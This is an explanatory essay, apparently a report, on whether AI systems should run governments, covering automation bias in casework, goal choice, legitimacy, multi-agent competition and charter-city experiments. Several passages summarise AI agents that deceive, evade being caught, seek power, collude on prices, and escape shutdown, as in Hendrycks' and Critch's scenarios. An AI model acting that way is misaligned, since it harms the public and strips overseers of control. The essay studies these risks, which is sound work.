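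The file then reaches an official with the legal power to decide. She has 80 files to finish in an eight-hour day, or six minutes for each. She can approve the refusal with one click. To overturn it, she would have to read all the documents and write her own decision, which might take 40 minutes. At that rate she would finish 12 files a day. She reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and approves it. At the end of the month, the office reports that its staff accepted 98 percent of the drafts, and the supplier cites this figure as proof that the drafts are accurate.

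A human in the loop is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. This official could catch only mistakes visible in the draft, which gave no sign that a report was missing. She also had a personal reason to follow the software. If it was wrong, she could at least point to the system, though her name would still be on the letter, whereas if she overrode it and was wrong, she would have ignored an expensive tool. Niu borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who absorb the blame for a system they do not control.

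Long before AI, ministers signed drafts they had not read, and the Ming secretaries were human. The main difference with AI is that a shared search system may overlook the same kind of document in every file, while 40 caseworkers would overlook different ones.

Niu suggests several remedies. The software could list the documents it left out and why, so that the official would see the physiotherapist's report. For serious decisions, the office could require her to open the evidence or write down her reasons before approving a draft, and it could attach the best argument against the draft. People independent of the system's developers could have the power to block its release. These measures would take time, and governments buy such systems largely in the hope of saving time. As a compromise, the office could check refusals closely and let most approvals through, because a wrong approval costs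 the city some money but a wrong refusal leaves a family in a flat it can't use.

The evidence that governments are already in this trap is weak. Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that as a country's online public services became more advanced, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there in a given year. Digital administrations may keep failures out of sight, as happened for years with Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, or they may have fewer of them. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the one that is covers only six countries. The account of how an overworked office comes to approve nearly everything is more convincing than these statistics.

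### Choosing the goal

Even an office with plenty of time would have to tell its software what to aim for. To choose between budgets, a system needs some way to rank them. It may predict that a plan will shorten bus journeys by four minutes and close a library, but the prediction doesn't show whether the exchange is worthwhile.

A hypothetical city has three districts of equal population and three possible budgets that cost the same. An AI forecasts how many euros a year the average household in each district would gain under each budget, and everyone trusts the forecasts.

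| Budget | North (richest) | Centre | South (poorest) | City average | Worst-served district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads and business sites | 900 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Some of each | 600 | 450 | 300 | 450 | 300 |
| Clinics and buses | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The AI should rank the roads first and the clinics last if the goal is the highest average gain, but reverse that order if the goal is to do as much as possible for the worst-served district. Both are reasonable measures of welfare.

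The council could ask for a mixture, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the worst-served district. Each budget's score is (1 − *w*) × the city average + *w* × the gain in the worst-served district. The roads score highest if *w* is below 0.2, the mixed budget if it is between 0.2 and one third, and the clinics if it is higher. The council could not determine *w* from more accurate forecasts, because choosing it means deciding how much the north should give up for the south, and people hold elections largely to settle such questions.

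If the council only tells the AI to improve welfare fairly, a weight still has to be chosen, and it will depend on how the AI happens to interpret "fairly". Lazar describes something similar in the first "constitution" that Anthropic used to train its AI model Claude. Its principles overlapped and had no order of priority, which left the model to do most of the interpreting and applying.

A goal can also go wrong when the measure stands in for something harder to count. Niu cites a widely used American health algorithm that was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need but ranked them by expected cost. Nobody had publicly decided that spending was a fair measure of illness. The algorithm gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the problem went largely unnoticed until outside researchers audited it.

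Technical AI safety work usually aims for alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the right objectives safely. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates this from the question of who had the right to set the objectives. An AI could follow the roads budget's goal perfectly, and people in the south could still ask who chose it. Even if the system learned the goal from residents, someone would still have to decide whether a strong objection counts for more than a mild preference, and whether to consider people not yet born.

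### Unelected officials

Unelected clerks, judges and central bankers already make many public decisions, and defenders of AI government can fairly cite them against anyone who thinks that only elected people may decide anything. But these officials have authority because a legislature created their posts and limited their powers. They must usually give reasons, and courts or senior officials can review what they do.

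Software could fit the same arrangement, so many critics can accept an AI that renews licences under a council's bylaw. But automation can also weaken the arrangement. Abiri notes that an agency may in effect change a rule by updating its model, without the public consultation that a written rule would have required. And an AI that set a government's goals would not be acting as a clerk, because a clerk's authority depends on someone else setting the goals.

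In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable the software becomes. They base this on the view that being answerable is part of what it means to govern, not on doubts about the quality of AI decisions. One of them is a member of the UAE prime minister's office, so the argument does not come only from outside government. They also warn that a government fails its people if it has legitimacy but cannot get anything done, or if it refuses to use a system that would clearly help them.

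### Legitimacy from results

Some people reject the distinction between ruling well and having the right to rule. In Cato Unbound (2006), Caplan told Estlund that "because I know best" is a much better answer to "what makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that superior knowledge is enough to make a boss legitimate.

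Thomas Mulligan argues that if reasonable objections can defeat rule by the knowledgeable, as Estlund's standard allows, they can also defeat democracy and every other plausible system, since some reasonable person will object to each. This is a serious problem for Estlund, and his answer depends on which objections count, a boundary he leaves open.

The philosopher Jason Brennan agrees that expertise does not entitle anyone to power, but he thinks incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. Caplan praises this argument in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. The argument might justify removing an incompetent council, but it would not show that an AI should replace it.

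Danaher himself thinks both results and procedures matter. A court shouldn't abuse witnesses even if that would make its verdicts more accurate, and people shouldn't have to accept a disastrous policy just because everyone had a chance to speak. This seems right, and it means that good results carry some weight in favour of AI. But people have to agree on which results are good. Nearly everyone wants pensions to arrive on time and in the right amount, so an AI that pays them more reliably has a strong claim to that job. An AI that chose the roads budget could achieve the highest average gain, but the south would have no reason to consider that a good result.

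### Consent at the ballot box

Voters could in principle authorise an AI to govern, and a few candidates have tested this. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to leave the decisions to VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter may hold office, OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and the ballot carried Miller's own name. He won about 3 percent of the vote in the August primary. In Britain's general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton with "AI Steve", an AI version of himself that discussed policy with residents, and received 179 votes.

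Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, announced in September 2025 that an AI would be its leader, with a doctoral student as its human representative. The party had won no seats in that year's elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house. These cases show little about how voters would treat a serious AI candidate, because unknown candidates and tiny parties usually lose anyway.

Opinion surveys show more interest than the election results suggest. For *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University in Spain surveyed people in 11 countries, including China and the United States. Among the European respondents, 51 percent would give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm. About 75 percent of Chinese respondents favoured the idea, while about 60 percent of Americans opposed it. The answers may partly reflect what people thought of their politicians, and the survey predates ChatGPT.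 In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), most respondents wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country, though most accepted some role for it in looking for benefit fraud. The two surveys used different questions in different places, so they do not show a trend.

Such surveys measure whether people believe that power is rightful, which is what Abiri means by legitimacy. People cooperate more readily with a government they accept. But a population can support a ruler who has no right to rule, so its belief does not prove that the power is rightful.

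An election victory would be better evidence of authorisation than a survey, but the majority would be consenting partly on behalf of people who voted no, whereas the patient in Estlund's example consents for herself. Democracies accept this because the losers can try again at the next election. If the vote handed over the choice of goals for good, neither the losers nor people who were still children at the time could change it later. Estlund doubts that governments rest on actual consent. He thinks people can be under an authority if it would have been wrong to refuse it, as with a decent jury system. But refusing rule by an AI whose judgement reasonable people doubt does not seem wrong.

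### Software that votes for its owner

AI might also let more people take part in government. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in a 2018 talk that each citizen could have a software agent that learns her views and votes on bills for her. Under this "augmented democracy", people would no longer need to choose one politician to represent them on everything from fishing quotas to criminal law.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). They took policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked people which they preferred. They then trained language models on some of the answers and used the models to predict the rest. The models predicted better than assuming that everyone would back the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics.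 Adding the models' predictions to a small sample of answers also gave a more accurate estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

This proposal answers some of the critics' concerns, because citizens would still set the goals. But a prediction of someone's vote is not her vote, because she might change her mind after hearing a neighbour's argument. Estlund thinks democracy makes tolerable decisions largely because people discuss them. If the agents voted while their owners ignored the bills, each citizen would be in the same position as the official with 80 files a day. An agent could avoid most of this problem by explaining each bill to its owner, giving her the best argument on each side and leaving the vote to her, though this would take some of the time Hidalgo hoped to save her.

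## The case that competition between AI systems would harm people

Suppose that AI rule could meet every objection about legitimacy. The residents of each city have freely authorised an AI and chosen its goals, and it pursues them faithfully. Some critics would still expect people to suffer, because an AI that serves one city well may do so at the expense of the next. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make this point about AI agents in general: matching each agent to its owner's wishes does not prevent conflict if the owners want different things. (The lead author is Lewis Hammond, who also worked on the study of agentic flooding, not Samuel Hammond of *AI and Leviathan*.)

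They sort failures in groups of agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, as when one car pulls left for an ambulance and the next pulls right. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and in local markets with two competitors it raised profit margins by 28 percent. Conflict broadly means any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others. Examples include wars, an overfished lake, and a race between governments to weaken their laws.

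Competition could harm people in three ways, even if no AI system is malicious. AI agents can overuse a shared resource, organisations that spend little on people can outgrow those that spend more, and two AI-run states can go to war because neither trusts the other's promises.

### Overusing a shared resource

Imagine ten firms in a free port that draw power from one station. An AI agent manages each firm's computing, and the station is already at full capacity. One more megawatt of computing would earn a firm 500 euros a day, but every megawatt above capacity slows everyone's machines and costs each of the ten firms 100 euros a day.

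An agent that considers only its own firm's profit will take the extra megawatt, because the firm comes out 400 euros ahead, even though the other nine firms lose 900 euros between them. The other agents make the same calculation, and once all ten take the extra megawatt, each firm earns an extra 500 euros but loses 1,000 to the slowdown. All ten are worse off than before, but no firm would gain by stopping alone, since it would give up 500 euros to save 100.

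People overgrazed pastures for the same reason long before there were computers, but AI makes such overuse quicker and easier. Hammond and colleagues give the small example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. A person would rarely bother to make all those calls. They also worry about assistants that constantly move their owners' savings to whichever bank pays most, which might start a run on an otherwise sound bank. In simulations, language models have often exhausted shared resources.

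This is still probably the easiest of the three problems to solve. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had maintained their pastures and fisheries for generations with rules they enforced themselves. In the port, a charge of 450 euros a day on each megawatt above capacity would remove the incentive to exceed it, and the port authority could collect the charge by reading the meters. A city can enforce similar rules for most of the resources its agents share. This is much harder when a resource crosses a border, as some rivers do, and no authority can charge everyone who uses it.

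### Organisations that spend less on people

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, people copy them, and some designs spread faster than others. He imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can also use illegal methods, so it will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy it. In this scenario, staff check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, their company drops the checks to save money.

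Hendrycks expects the AI agents that spread to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules, even if nobody intends this. He calls them "selfish", meaning that they gain influence at people's expense, whatever their motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his paper, applies the term even to an AI that helps people develop systems that are smarter but harder to understand, because people lose some control as a result.

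The argument is weaker where breaking the law is expensive. If a crime earns a company a million euros and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, a fine of more than 20 million means the crime loses money on average. An agent with fewer scruples then gains no advantage from being willing to commit it. People also choose which systems to copy, much as farmers chose docile cattle to breed. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, think that agents built to pursue their own survival are unlikely to become common, because they would be dangerous and of little use to buyers. They expect most agents to act for their owners.

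But owners also compete. Two organisations, each worth a million euros, might leave most of their operating decisions to AI. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year. The other grows by 8 percent because it spends 2 percent of its value each year on human interests, such as higher wages, cleaner air around its plants and staff who check the AI's decisions.

After *t* years, the more generous organisation's share of their combined wealth is 1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.08)^*t*). It falls from 50 percent at the start to about 29 percent after 50 years and about 14 percent after 100, without either organisation attacking the other or breaking a law.

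After 50 years the generous organisation is worth about 47 million euros and spends far more on people than it did at the start. Its shrinking share matters mainly when both organisations bid for something whose supply does not grow with them, such as land near a city or water from a river. By then the other organisation is worth about 117 million euros and can outbid both the generous organisation and the people who live there.

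This harm would not necessarily count as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the two organisations may both benefit from trading with each other while bystanders lose.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a story about where such growth might lead. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then let it manage the staff directly, because companies that refuse fall behind. Largely automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and the last human workers leave with generous payouts.

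Consumers are pleased at first because goods are cheap and plentiful. Competition law that judges companies by their effect on consumers therefore offers no grounds to act. By the time people realise that the companies are working towards something else, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies go on using farmland, drinking water and even oxygen until people cannot survive.

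Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original the companies stop using banks. The ending stays the same, because the pressure to produce faster does not depend on who takes which step. He compares this pressure to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she soon catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold back one member. He therefore thinks making individual AI systems safer is necessary but may not be enough, and he would also like to reduce the competitive pressure.

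A sceptic could reply that a fully automated company whose AI really serves its shareholders could join the web too. It would be just as fast, trade with the same partners, and have no reason to use up its shareholders' drinking water. This is a good reply for people who own shares, but those who own none would have to rely on the shareholders' goodwill or on the law, and they might have less bargaining power than workers have today.

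The story also depends on governments failing repeatedly while voters can see the factories and are short of drinking water. Critch does not claim to know how likely that is. His versions of the story show that several sequences of events could end badly, but he wrote them all to end that way, so they cannot show how many others would end well.

### Testing the growth example

The growth example has similar weaknesses, and its result depends heavily on what one assumes.

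| Assumption | Generous organisation's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 10 and 8 percent | 29% | 14% |
| The gap closes after 20 years | 41% | 41% |
| The law makes both spend the same on people | 50% | 50% |
| The generous organisation matches its rival's growth for 50 years, then spends | 50% | 29% |

A gap in growth rates is unlikely to stay fixed for a century. Fast-growing companies usually slow down as they run out of customers or good managers, and money spent on people can pay for itself when healthy staff work better or customers trust the company more. AI might weaken some of these effects. An organisation can copy a good AI manager at little cost, and it gains less from a healthy workforce if it has hardly any workers.

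Taxes and laws could remove the gap. If every organisation had to spend the same share on clean air and safety checks, the generous one would not fall behind by doing so. Alternatively, a yearly tax of about 1.8 percent on the faster organisation's wealth would cut its growth to 8 percent, and the government could spend the money on residents.

Such laws are hard to pass and to keep. In one of Critch's versions, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how governments, under pressure from geopolitical rivals and desperate for growth, might give AI companies their own, lighter set of laws. The companies could then buy up other businesses more easily, and an "AI black hole" would absorb industries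 such as energy and logistics. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He sees competition policy as one of the main ways to prevent it, and governments already know how to block mergers.

The last row of the table covers an option that the original example leaves out, in which the generous organisation grows first and spends later. Paul Christiano (2019) develops a more general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some games cannot have a sure way to win because the first player could use it too. Christiano considers a world with "unaligned" AI systems, meaning ones whose aims people do not share. If a group of people with similar resources could copy whatever such a system does to gain influence, they would keep roughly their share of power and could decide later what to do with it.

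In the example, an organisation that waited 50 years would be worth 117 million euros. It could then give 70 million to people and still be as large as one that had been generous all along, which would have given away only about 11 million. On these numbers, waiting is far better for people in the long run but much worse for those who need clean air now, many of whom would die before the money was given. If the rival is still growing at 10 percent when the spending begins, waiting only postpones the decline.

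Christiano does not treat the assumption as obviously true. In a discussion below his essay, he worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Another commenter, Wei Dai, raises a harder problem. An AI that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, and people may not understand the subtler strategies of an AI that defers to nobody well enough to copy them. Christiano answers that users can give a broad instruction, such as to make money and keep them in control of it, and leave the strategy to the AI.

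The strategy-stealing reply works only if those who rely on it can tell whether they are still in control. An organisation that pays human staff to check its AI has a reason not to postpone that expense, because after 50 years without checks it might no longer be generous. The reply is therefore a good answer for spending that can wait, such as a fund for parks, but a poor one for oversight.

### States that cannot trust each other's promises

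AI-run states would have fewer ways to settle disputes than AI-run companies, because they would have no government above them to enforce a contract. That alone does not explain why they would fight, since war destroys things both sides want, and they should prefer to agree on the division a war would probably have produced. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding such a bargain.

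Suppose two states both claim a territory worth 100 billion euros. The stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10 billion. On average, war is worth 50 billion to the stronger state (60 − 10) and 30 billion to the weaker one (40 − 10). Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 billion leaves both better off than war would.

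Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The stronger state may have a secret cyberweapon that raises its chance of winning to 75 percent, so it will accept no less than 65 billion. If its rival doesn't know about the weapon and thinks the chances are even, it will offer at most 60 billion. The stronger state could reveal the weapon, but then its rival could build a defence. It could claim to have a weapon without revealing it, but a bluffing state would make the same claim.

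The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain. Suppose both sides know that new technology will raise the stronger state's chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent next year. From then on, the stronger state will accept no less than 80 billion, which leaves its rival at most 20 billion. Both would gain if the stronger state could commit to today's division, but nothing would force it to keep its promise. The weaker state can expect 30 billion from fighting now, so it attacks. Some historians similarly explain the First World War as the result of Germany's fear of a rising Russia.

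Advances in AI could cause such a shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build AI far more capable than people. It argues that both problems, especially the lack of commitment, create a significant risk that a state will attack before its rival builds such AI. This risk exists even if people run both governments.

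It is uncertain whether AI-run states would trust each other more or less than human governments do. Hammond and colleagues note that one program can in principle read another's code or run it on test cases to predict what it will do. A program can also reliably delete a secret, which a diplomat cannot do. These possibilities might help with both of Fearon's problems, but they are largely theoretical. A state could show inspectors one program and run another. It could also replace an honest program the next day, so other states could rely on its promise only as far as they could be sure that nobody would change the software.

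A commitment that nobody can revoke is dangerous because an error can set it off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear strike even if its leaders were dead. People had less power to stop a strike, which made the threat of retaliation more believable but also meant that a false alarm could have been catastrophic. Critch describes a "flash war" in which two countries set their systems to retaliate automatically and one of the systems malfunctions. In a second version, officials decide whether to retaliate, but they have public orders to do so and the faulty system gives them false information, so the war still happens.

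Even people who can intervene may not do so. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

These dangers arise between states. Two AI-run cities in the same country could have a dispute over a river, but a court could settle it and the national government could enforce the ruling.

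### Electricity and chips

No AI-run organisations or states exist, so there is no direct evidence about how they would compete. The nearest present case is the competition between companies for electricity and chips for their data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. People at these companies decide where to build, sign the contracts and answer to shareholders. The case can show how much strain the growth of AI puts on shared supplies, but not how AI systems would behave if they made these decisions.

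*Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption. It expected this to rise to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. These figures include data centres that do no AI work.

A small share of world electricity demand can be a large share of one region's. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough power stations for future peaks in demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and the next two auctions ended at a price cap of about $330. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the $270 auction to data centres. Households pay part of that through their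 bills, although the companies running the data centres did not set out to harm them. High prices also encourage companies to build power stations, but building one takes years.

Something similar has happened with memory chips. AI computers need large amounts of memory, and the factories that make it also supply phones and home computers. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron said that data centres had caused a surge in demand, and that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. A shopper who pays more for a laptop has lost much less than a person without drinking water in Critch's story, but both were outbid by an industry.

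Texas shows how hard it can be even to measure the demand for electricity. By the end of 2025, companies had requested more than 200 gigawatts from the state's main grid for large new users, most of it for data centres. The grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts, in August 2023. Many of the projects will never be built, because developers apply in several places and build in one, like the assistant that books every restaurant. A 2025 state law makes large users pay to have their applications studied and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. It also allows the grid operator to cut off new large users in an emergency.

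In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals. The pause is some evidence that governments would be less helpless than they are in the production web scenario, because Texas made developers wait even though it has worked hard to attract data centres. But developers in a hurry can apply in other states, and if enough of them do, Texas will have to decide how much investment it is prepared to lose.

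## The case that competition would keep AI-run governments in check

Some people think the best protection against bad AI rule is the pressure residents put on a badly run city's government when they leave. Developers weaken regulators in Texas in the same way when they leave for a state with looser rules. Supporters of this view fear one AI system that runs everything more than rivalry between many, because people ruled by a single system would have nothing to compare it with and nowhere else to go.

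Suppose any AI that runs a city has a 10 percent chance of developing a serious flaw, such as refusing benefits to people who are entitled to them. If one AI runs ten cities, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten suffer. If ten unrelated AI systems run one city each, one city will still suffer on average, but the chance that all ten do is one in 10 billion. Residents of the affected city can also see that people in other cities get their benefits, so they have grounds to complain and another city to move to.

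*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. If there is only one system and its goals are slightly wrong, or conditions change in a way its training did not cover, there is no other system to take over and no competitor to expose the fault.

The ten-city example holds only if the cities' flaws are unrelated and a flaw in one city does not hurt the other nine, and both assumptions are doubtful.

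### Choosing a city

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the classic account of how residents might discipline a city in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Other economists had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public services, because people who expect to be taxed according to their wishes have a reason to understate them. Tiebout replied that people reveal their wishes when they choose where to live. A family with children picks a town with good schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal golf course.

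His model has seven assumptions. People can move freely, know what every community charges and offers, have many communities to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. One community's services do not affect other communities. Each community has an ideal size, set by something fixed such as the length of its beach. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose them.

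Tiebout's model assumes that people are perfectly informed and perfectly mobile, though he knew they are not. AI could make the model somewhat more realistic, since an assistant could compare the taxes and schools of 50 cities in minutes.

Evidence suggests that people do choose this way. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (Nechyba, 2007) reviews many studies that found houses cost more where public services are better and less where taxes are higher. American metropolitan areas with more competition between school districts seem to get better schools at lower cost, though economists have disputed one of the main studies.

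Residents' freedom to leave still restrains a wasteful city less than one might hope, because the supply of land is fixed. If a city's AI wastes 1,000 euros of each household's taxes every year, buyers will pay about 20,000 euros less for a house there, assuming an interest rate of 5 percent. An owner who leaves has to sell at the lower price, so she loses the money whether she goes or stays. The lower price compensates the buyer for the waste, so he has little reason to avoid the city. The houses stay full and the waste can continue. Nechyba explains that competition limits the waste but does not remove it. Even if other cities could quickly copy a good AI administration, they could not copy a harbour that makes people want to live in a particular city.

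### Comparing the neighbours

Competition can also help people who never move. Few voters know whether 900 euros a year is a fair price for rubbish collection, but they may question it when the next town charges 600. Tiebout noted that a city manager whose costs are higher than those of similar communities will soon lose their job, partly because their costs are public.

Timothy Besley and Anne Case tested this idea in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), using data on American governors from 1960 to 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose the next election, but less so if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. Governors responded to their neighbours' taxes only if term limits allowed them to stand again.

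Many residents pay no attention to such comparisons. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes the resulting puzzle: areas with many local governments supplied public services more efficiently than areas with one large government, yet surveys found that citizens knew little about what their governments did. One possible explanation is that a minority of residents who compare carefully is enough to make governments improve services for everyone, just as a supermarket that lowers its prices to keep careful shoppers also lowers them for other customers.

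These comparisons would keep an AI-run city's government in check only if a poor result had consequences for it. The governors in Besley and Case's study could lose office. If nobody can replace the AI, residents learn from a comparison only that they would be better off elsewhere.

### Resources without a single ruler

Elinor Ostrom's research suggests that people who share a resource can sometimes protect it without a single ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along by one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was hard because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was.

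Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, the users helped make the rules, the people who checked compliance answered to the users, penalties started small, and higher governments left the group free to organise. She also studied groups that failed, including fishers elsewhere in Turkey. Her cases show that self-government can work, but not how often it does.

The ten AI-run firms in the free port could agree on a similar rota for electricity, and their meters would reveal any cheating at once, but punishing it might be harder. Villagers know who cheated and expect to live beside them for decades, whereas AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries. Trivedi and colleagues add that a company can retrain its system or run it through a shell company, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

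### Charter cities and network states

A charter city is a new city that a national government allows to have its own rules and administration. The economist Paul Romer, who popularised the idea in 2009, wanted these cities to start on empty land so that only people who chose to move there would live under the new rules. McBride explains in *He declared a new country governed by AI* that a network state would begin as a virtual community and later crowdfund territory and gain diplomatic recognition. McBride also reports that the crypto entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan has organised yearly conferences since 2023 to promote the idea.

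Both ideas offer supporters of AI rule an answer to the problem of consent, because each adult who moves to an AI-run charter city chooses to be governed that way. A few thousand volunteers could try the system before anyone else had to live under it. However, their children would not have chosen it, and people with nowhere better to go would have had little choice.

In Samuel Hammond's forecast for the Foundation for American Innovation, company towns compete by offering different bundles of rights and services. He thinks people may find private operators easier to trust than governments, because the operators have reputations to protect and contracts that bind them. But by the 2040s in his forecast, most people who cannot afford private security stay inside their city's limits because armed gangs roam the countryside, so a right to leave would be of little use to them.

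The best-known charter city project, Próspera on the Honduran island of Roatán, is run by a private company rather than an AI. The Honduran congress repealed the law that allowed the project in 2022, and the supreme court ruled against the law in 2024. The company has claimed almost $11 billion from Honduras. Such a claim might reassure investors that a government cannot easily change the rules, but it also makes it expensive for the host country's voters to reverse the decision to allow a charter city.

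### An island with one resident

At least one project does promise government by AI. In 2025 the British entrepreneur Dan Thomson announced that chatbots would govern Sensay Island, a Philippine island he named after his AI company. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) lists a cabinet of 17, with Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister and Sun Tzu as defence minister. People who register as "e-residents" are supposed to submit proposals, which the chatbots will debate and vote on.

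Thomson told Tech.eu that the island was "basically one hut and a caretaker named Mike". A year after the launch, McBride found that Mike was still its only inhabitant. Thomson said he had a lease and development rights, but did not respond when asked to confirm the documents. No country recognises the island as a state. By Thomson's count, about 12,000 people have registered an interest in residency, and the programme is due to start in 2027.

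According to Ta Nea's *Πώς θα είναι το πρώτο νησί που θα το κυβερνά η AI* (2026), an assembly of nine elected residents can overturn the chatbots' decisions, but only one person lives on the island. People also have to carry out the decisions, and Thomson told McBride that it was difficult to find an impartial person who would follow every one exactly. He expects the chatbots to hire contractors themselves once they have bank cards and crypto wallets.

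So far, the island has attracted attention and sign-ups with such a promise. But it has no residents, so it cannot show whether people's freedom to leave keeps an AI government in check. Thomson also describes the island as a way to show governments that AI can act as an advisory body, a much smaller role than running a country.

Bacchi (2020) reported that the architecture firm BIG and the technology company Terminus were planning a development in Chongqing, China, described in similar language as "run entirely by AI". The examples included robots that deliver coffee and office chairs that rearrange themselves after a meeting. These are building management tasks and would not replace the work of a city council.

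### Competition between the systems

Some writers would also use competition inside a government. K. Eric Drexler argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people can get AI systems to check one another if the systems are varied enough to make collusion difficult. A city might have one AI draft its budget and reward an AI from a different developer for finding mistakes in it. The city could also stop buying from AI agents with a record of breaking agreements.

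Trivedi and colleagues discuss such markets, with rules for bidding, reputation and communication, but they doubt that competition alone would make agents cooperate. They cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level or divided markets between them. AI-run cities might likewise settle on similarly high fees and poor services. Residents who compared their city with its neighbours would then wrongly conclude that they were paying a fair price.

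The systems may also be more alike than they look. If all ten cities in the earlier example bought the same model and it misread letters about disability, it would probably do so in every city, and residents could not discover the mistake by comparing their city with its neighbors. Buying from different companies helps only partly. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one popular set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

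Two copies of the same model can still bargain hard against each other if their owners want different things, but a second copy is a poor choice for checking the first one's work.

### Who can leave

The freedom to leave protects people who can move and whom other places want. Many people can't easily move because of a job or an elderly parent. A mother whose housing office wrongly refused her a larger flat has a strong reason to leave, but another city might not want a family that needs expensive support and pays little tax. Threatening to leave also gives her little leverage unless her current city needs her money or work.

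Nechyba explains that richer households gain by keeping poorer ones out, because poorer households pay less in local taxes than their services cost. They can do this, for example, through zoning rules against cheap housing. In his model of American school districts, the average rich community has four to five times the mean income of the average poor one. Adding private schools to the model halves this segregation, because parents who pay for private school can live in a cheaper district.

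Studies of real neighbourhoods also found large effects. Few mainly black neighbourhoods in American metropolitan areas have good local amenities, so black families often have to move to mainly white areas to get them. In research that Nechyba cites, racial sorting accounts for half the gap between black and white households in access to amenities such as good schools and protection from crime. Other research found that a better school raises local house prices only modestly at first, but the effect grows two- to threefold as richer families move in and attract others.

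An AI-run city could sort people more precisely than a zoning law can, by forecasting how much each applicant would cost the city and pay into it before deciding whether to admit them. A national government could forbid this, or pay cities more for residents who need more support. Without such rules, competition would give the best AI administration to the people who already have the most choice.

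### Lower taxes and weaker safeguards

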